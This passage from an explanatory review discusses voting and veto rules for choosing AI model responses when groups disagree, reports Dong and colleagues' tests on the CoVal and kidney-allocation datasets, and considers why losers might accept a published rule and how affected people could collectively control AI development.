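Communities B and C, which make up 44% of the population, find P unacceptable and rank two thirds of the candidates above it. The first veto rule requires them to rank only 56% above it, so they can block P even though a majority accepts it. In the last column, community A no longer accepts M, so the preferred rule leaves no response. The developer must then decide what the model should do, and declining to answer may be unacceptable to some people too.

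Near-copies of a candidate can weaken the veto because it depends on the share of candidates ranked above that candidate. If the model writes P twice, B and C rank only half the candidates above P, and P passes the first veto rule. The model would have to write eight versions of P for it to pass the preferred rule.

Dong and colleagues compared the rules on five datasets, including 319 cases from the CoVal dataset. In each case, annotators ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could flag any of them as unacceptable. In 50 of these, majority acceptance let through a response that a group could have blocked with less than its proportional veto. It did the same in 37 of 60 cases about kidney allocation. The disapproval veto core avoided this, but in 52 CoVal cases it let through a response that fewer than half the annotators accepted. The researchers' preferred rule made neither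 mistake, as they had already proved.

In 175 of the CoVal cases, annotators unanimously accepted at least one response. This suggests that people who disagree about the best response can often agree on one they can accept. However, flagging was optional, so some annotators may not have flagged responses they found unacceptable. The tests show that majority acceptance fails minorities in real data, but they don't show how a model trained within these limits would behave. Dong and colleagues also assume that people report their views honestly.

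This kind of consent doesn't replace individual rights, because one person in a group of a thousand can be sure of blocking only about one response in a thousand, however badly the remaining responses would harm her.

### Why the losing side might accept a rule

When everyone has to live with the same answer, some people will lose. A developer may be unable to convince the losers that the answer is right, but could still give them reasons to accept how it was chosen: they knew the rule in advance, it counted their views equally, and they could win next time. On this argument, a visible rule can bind people who would rightly object if a company imposed the same answer on its own authority.

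The answer alone can't show whether people had a say in it. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, divide a decision into people's input, the rule and the outcome, and note that people care about the rule as well as the outcome. In the running example, majority voting and a rule that always obeys community A both select P, but only majority voting gives B and C a reason to accept it. Similarly, a trained model could reproduce the results of a fair vote without anyone having voted, which wouldn't satisfy people who wanted a say.

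A developer that relies on this argument therefore has to publish the rule and each group's weight before knowing who will win, then follow the rule or admit when it doesn't. It also has to justify how it chooses raters. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using methods for selecting representative citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their votes. Hiring whoever is available on a labelling platform gives the public much less reason to accept the result.

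Publishing a rule may not be enough. Schuster and Kilov compare AI systems with unelected officials, such as those in public health. People have good reason to accept many of these officials' decisions because elected institutions oversee the officials, who can also give reasons that others can challenge. The comparison suggests that a developer should answer to an outside body and give people a way to contest what the model does to them. Schuster and Kilov would put more effort into this than into involving more people in training.

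The promise that losers could win next time is false if the same communities always lose, as B and C would if A had a majority on every question. Bachmann and colleagues therefore want to judge AI systems over a series of decisions. In the simplest version, a group that makes up 30% of those affected should be able to influence at least 30% of the decisions.

Private ownership also weakens the comparison with elections. A company writes the rule, chooses the voters and can ignore the result, whereas a government that loses an election has to leave office. Steingrüber and Baum see preventing illegitimate coercion as a serious challenge even for democratic approaches, and call for safeguards against monopolies in AI. Someone who can easily switch to another model has less reason to complain about losing a vote than someone whose employer or government uses only one.

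### Collective control of AI development

By the time annotators compare responses, a company has already decided what to build, which data to use and what the system is for. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the people affected should have a say in these decisions too. They call this collective control, and match each stage of development with a type of voting problem:

| Stage | What people would decide | Suggested approach |
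|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Whether to allow a use, and the standards it must meet | Take the median of the thresholds people propose |
| Training data | The mix of sources and the types to exclude | Divide the dataset in line with people's preferred shares |
| Written principles | Which principles guide the model | Elect a set of principles that represents different groups |
| Use after release | Which sources and principles shape the answers | Vote on general policies, since a vote on each answer is impractical |

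Authorisation lets people decide against building a system, which they can't do by voting on its responses. For example, they might allow software that screens job applications only if its measured bias stays below a limit they set.

Bachmann and colleagues also propose tests for the finished system. Under the "participation" axiom, stating her preferences should never get someone a result she likes less. Testers could count how often a system violates it. They could also compare the system's answer with the one it gives when it ignores everyone's input. If everyone prefers the answer that ignores their input, collecting preferences has made things worse.

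Bachmann and colleagues propose a framework, but they recommend no complete procedure, report no experiments, and leave open who counts as affected. They want people to decide democratically how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, but someone would first have to choose the council.
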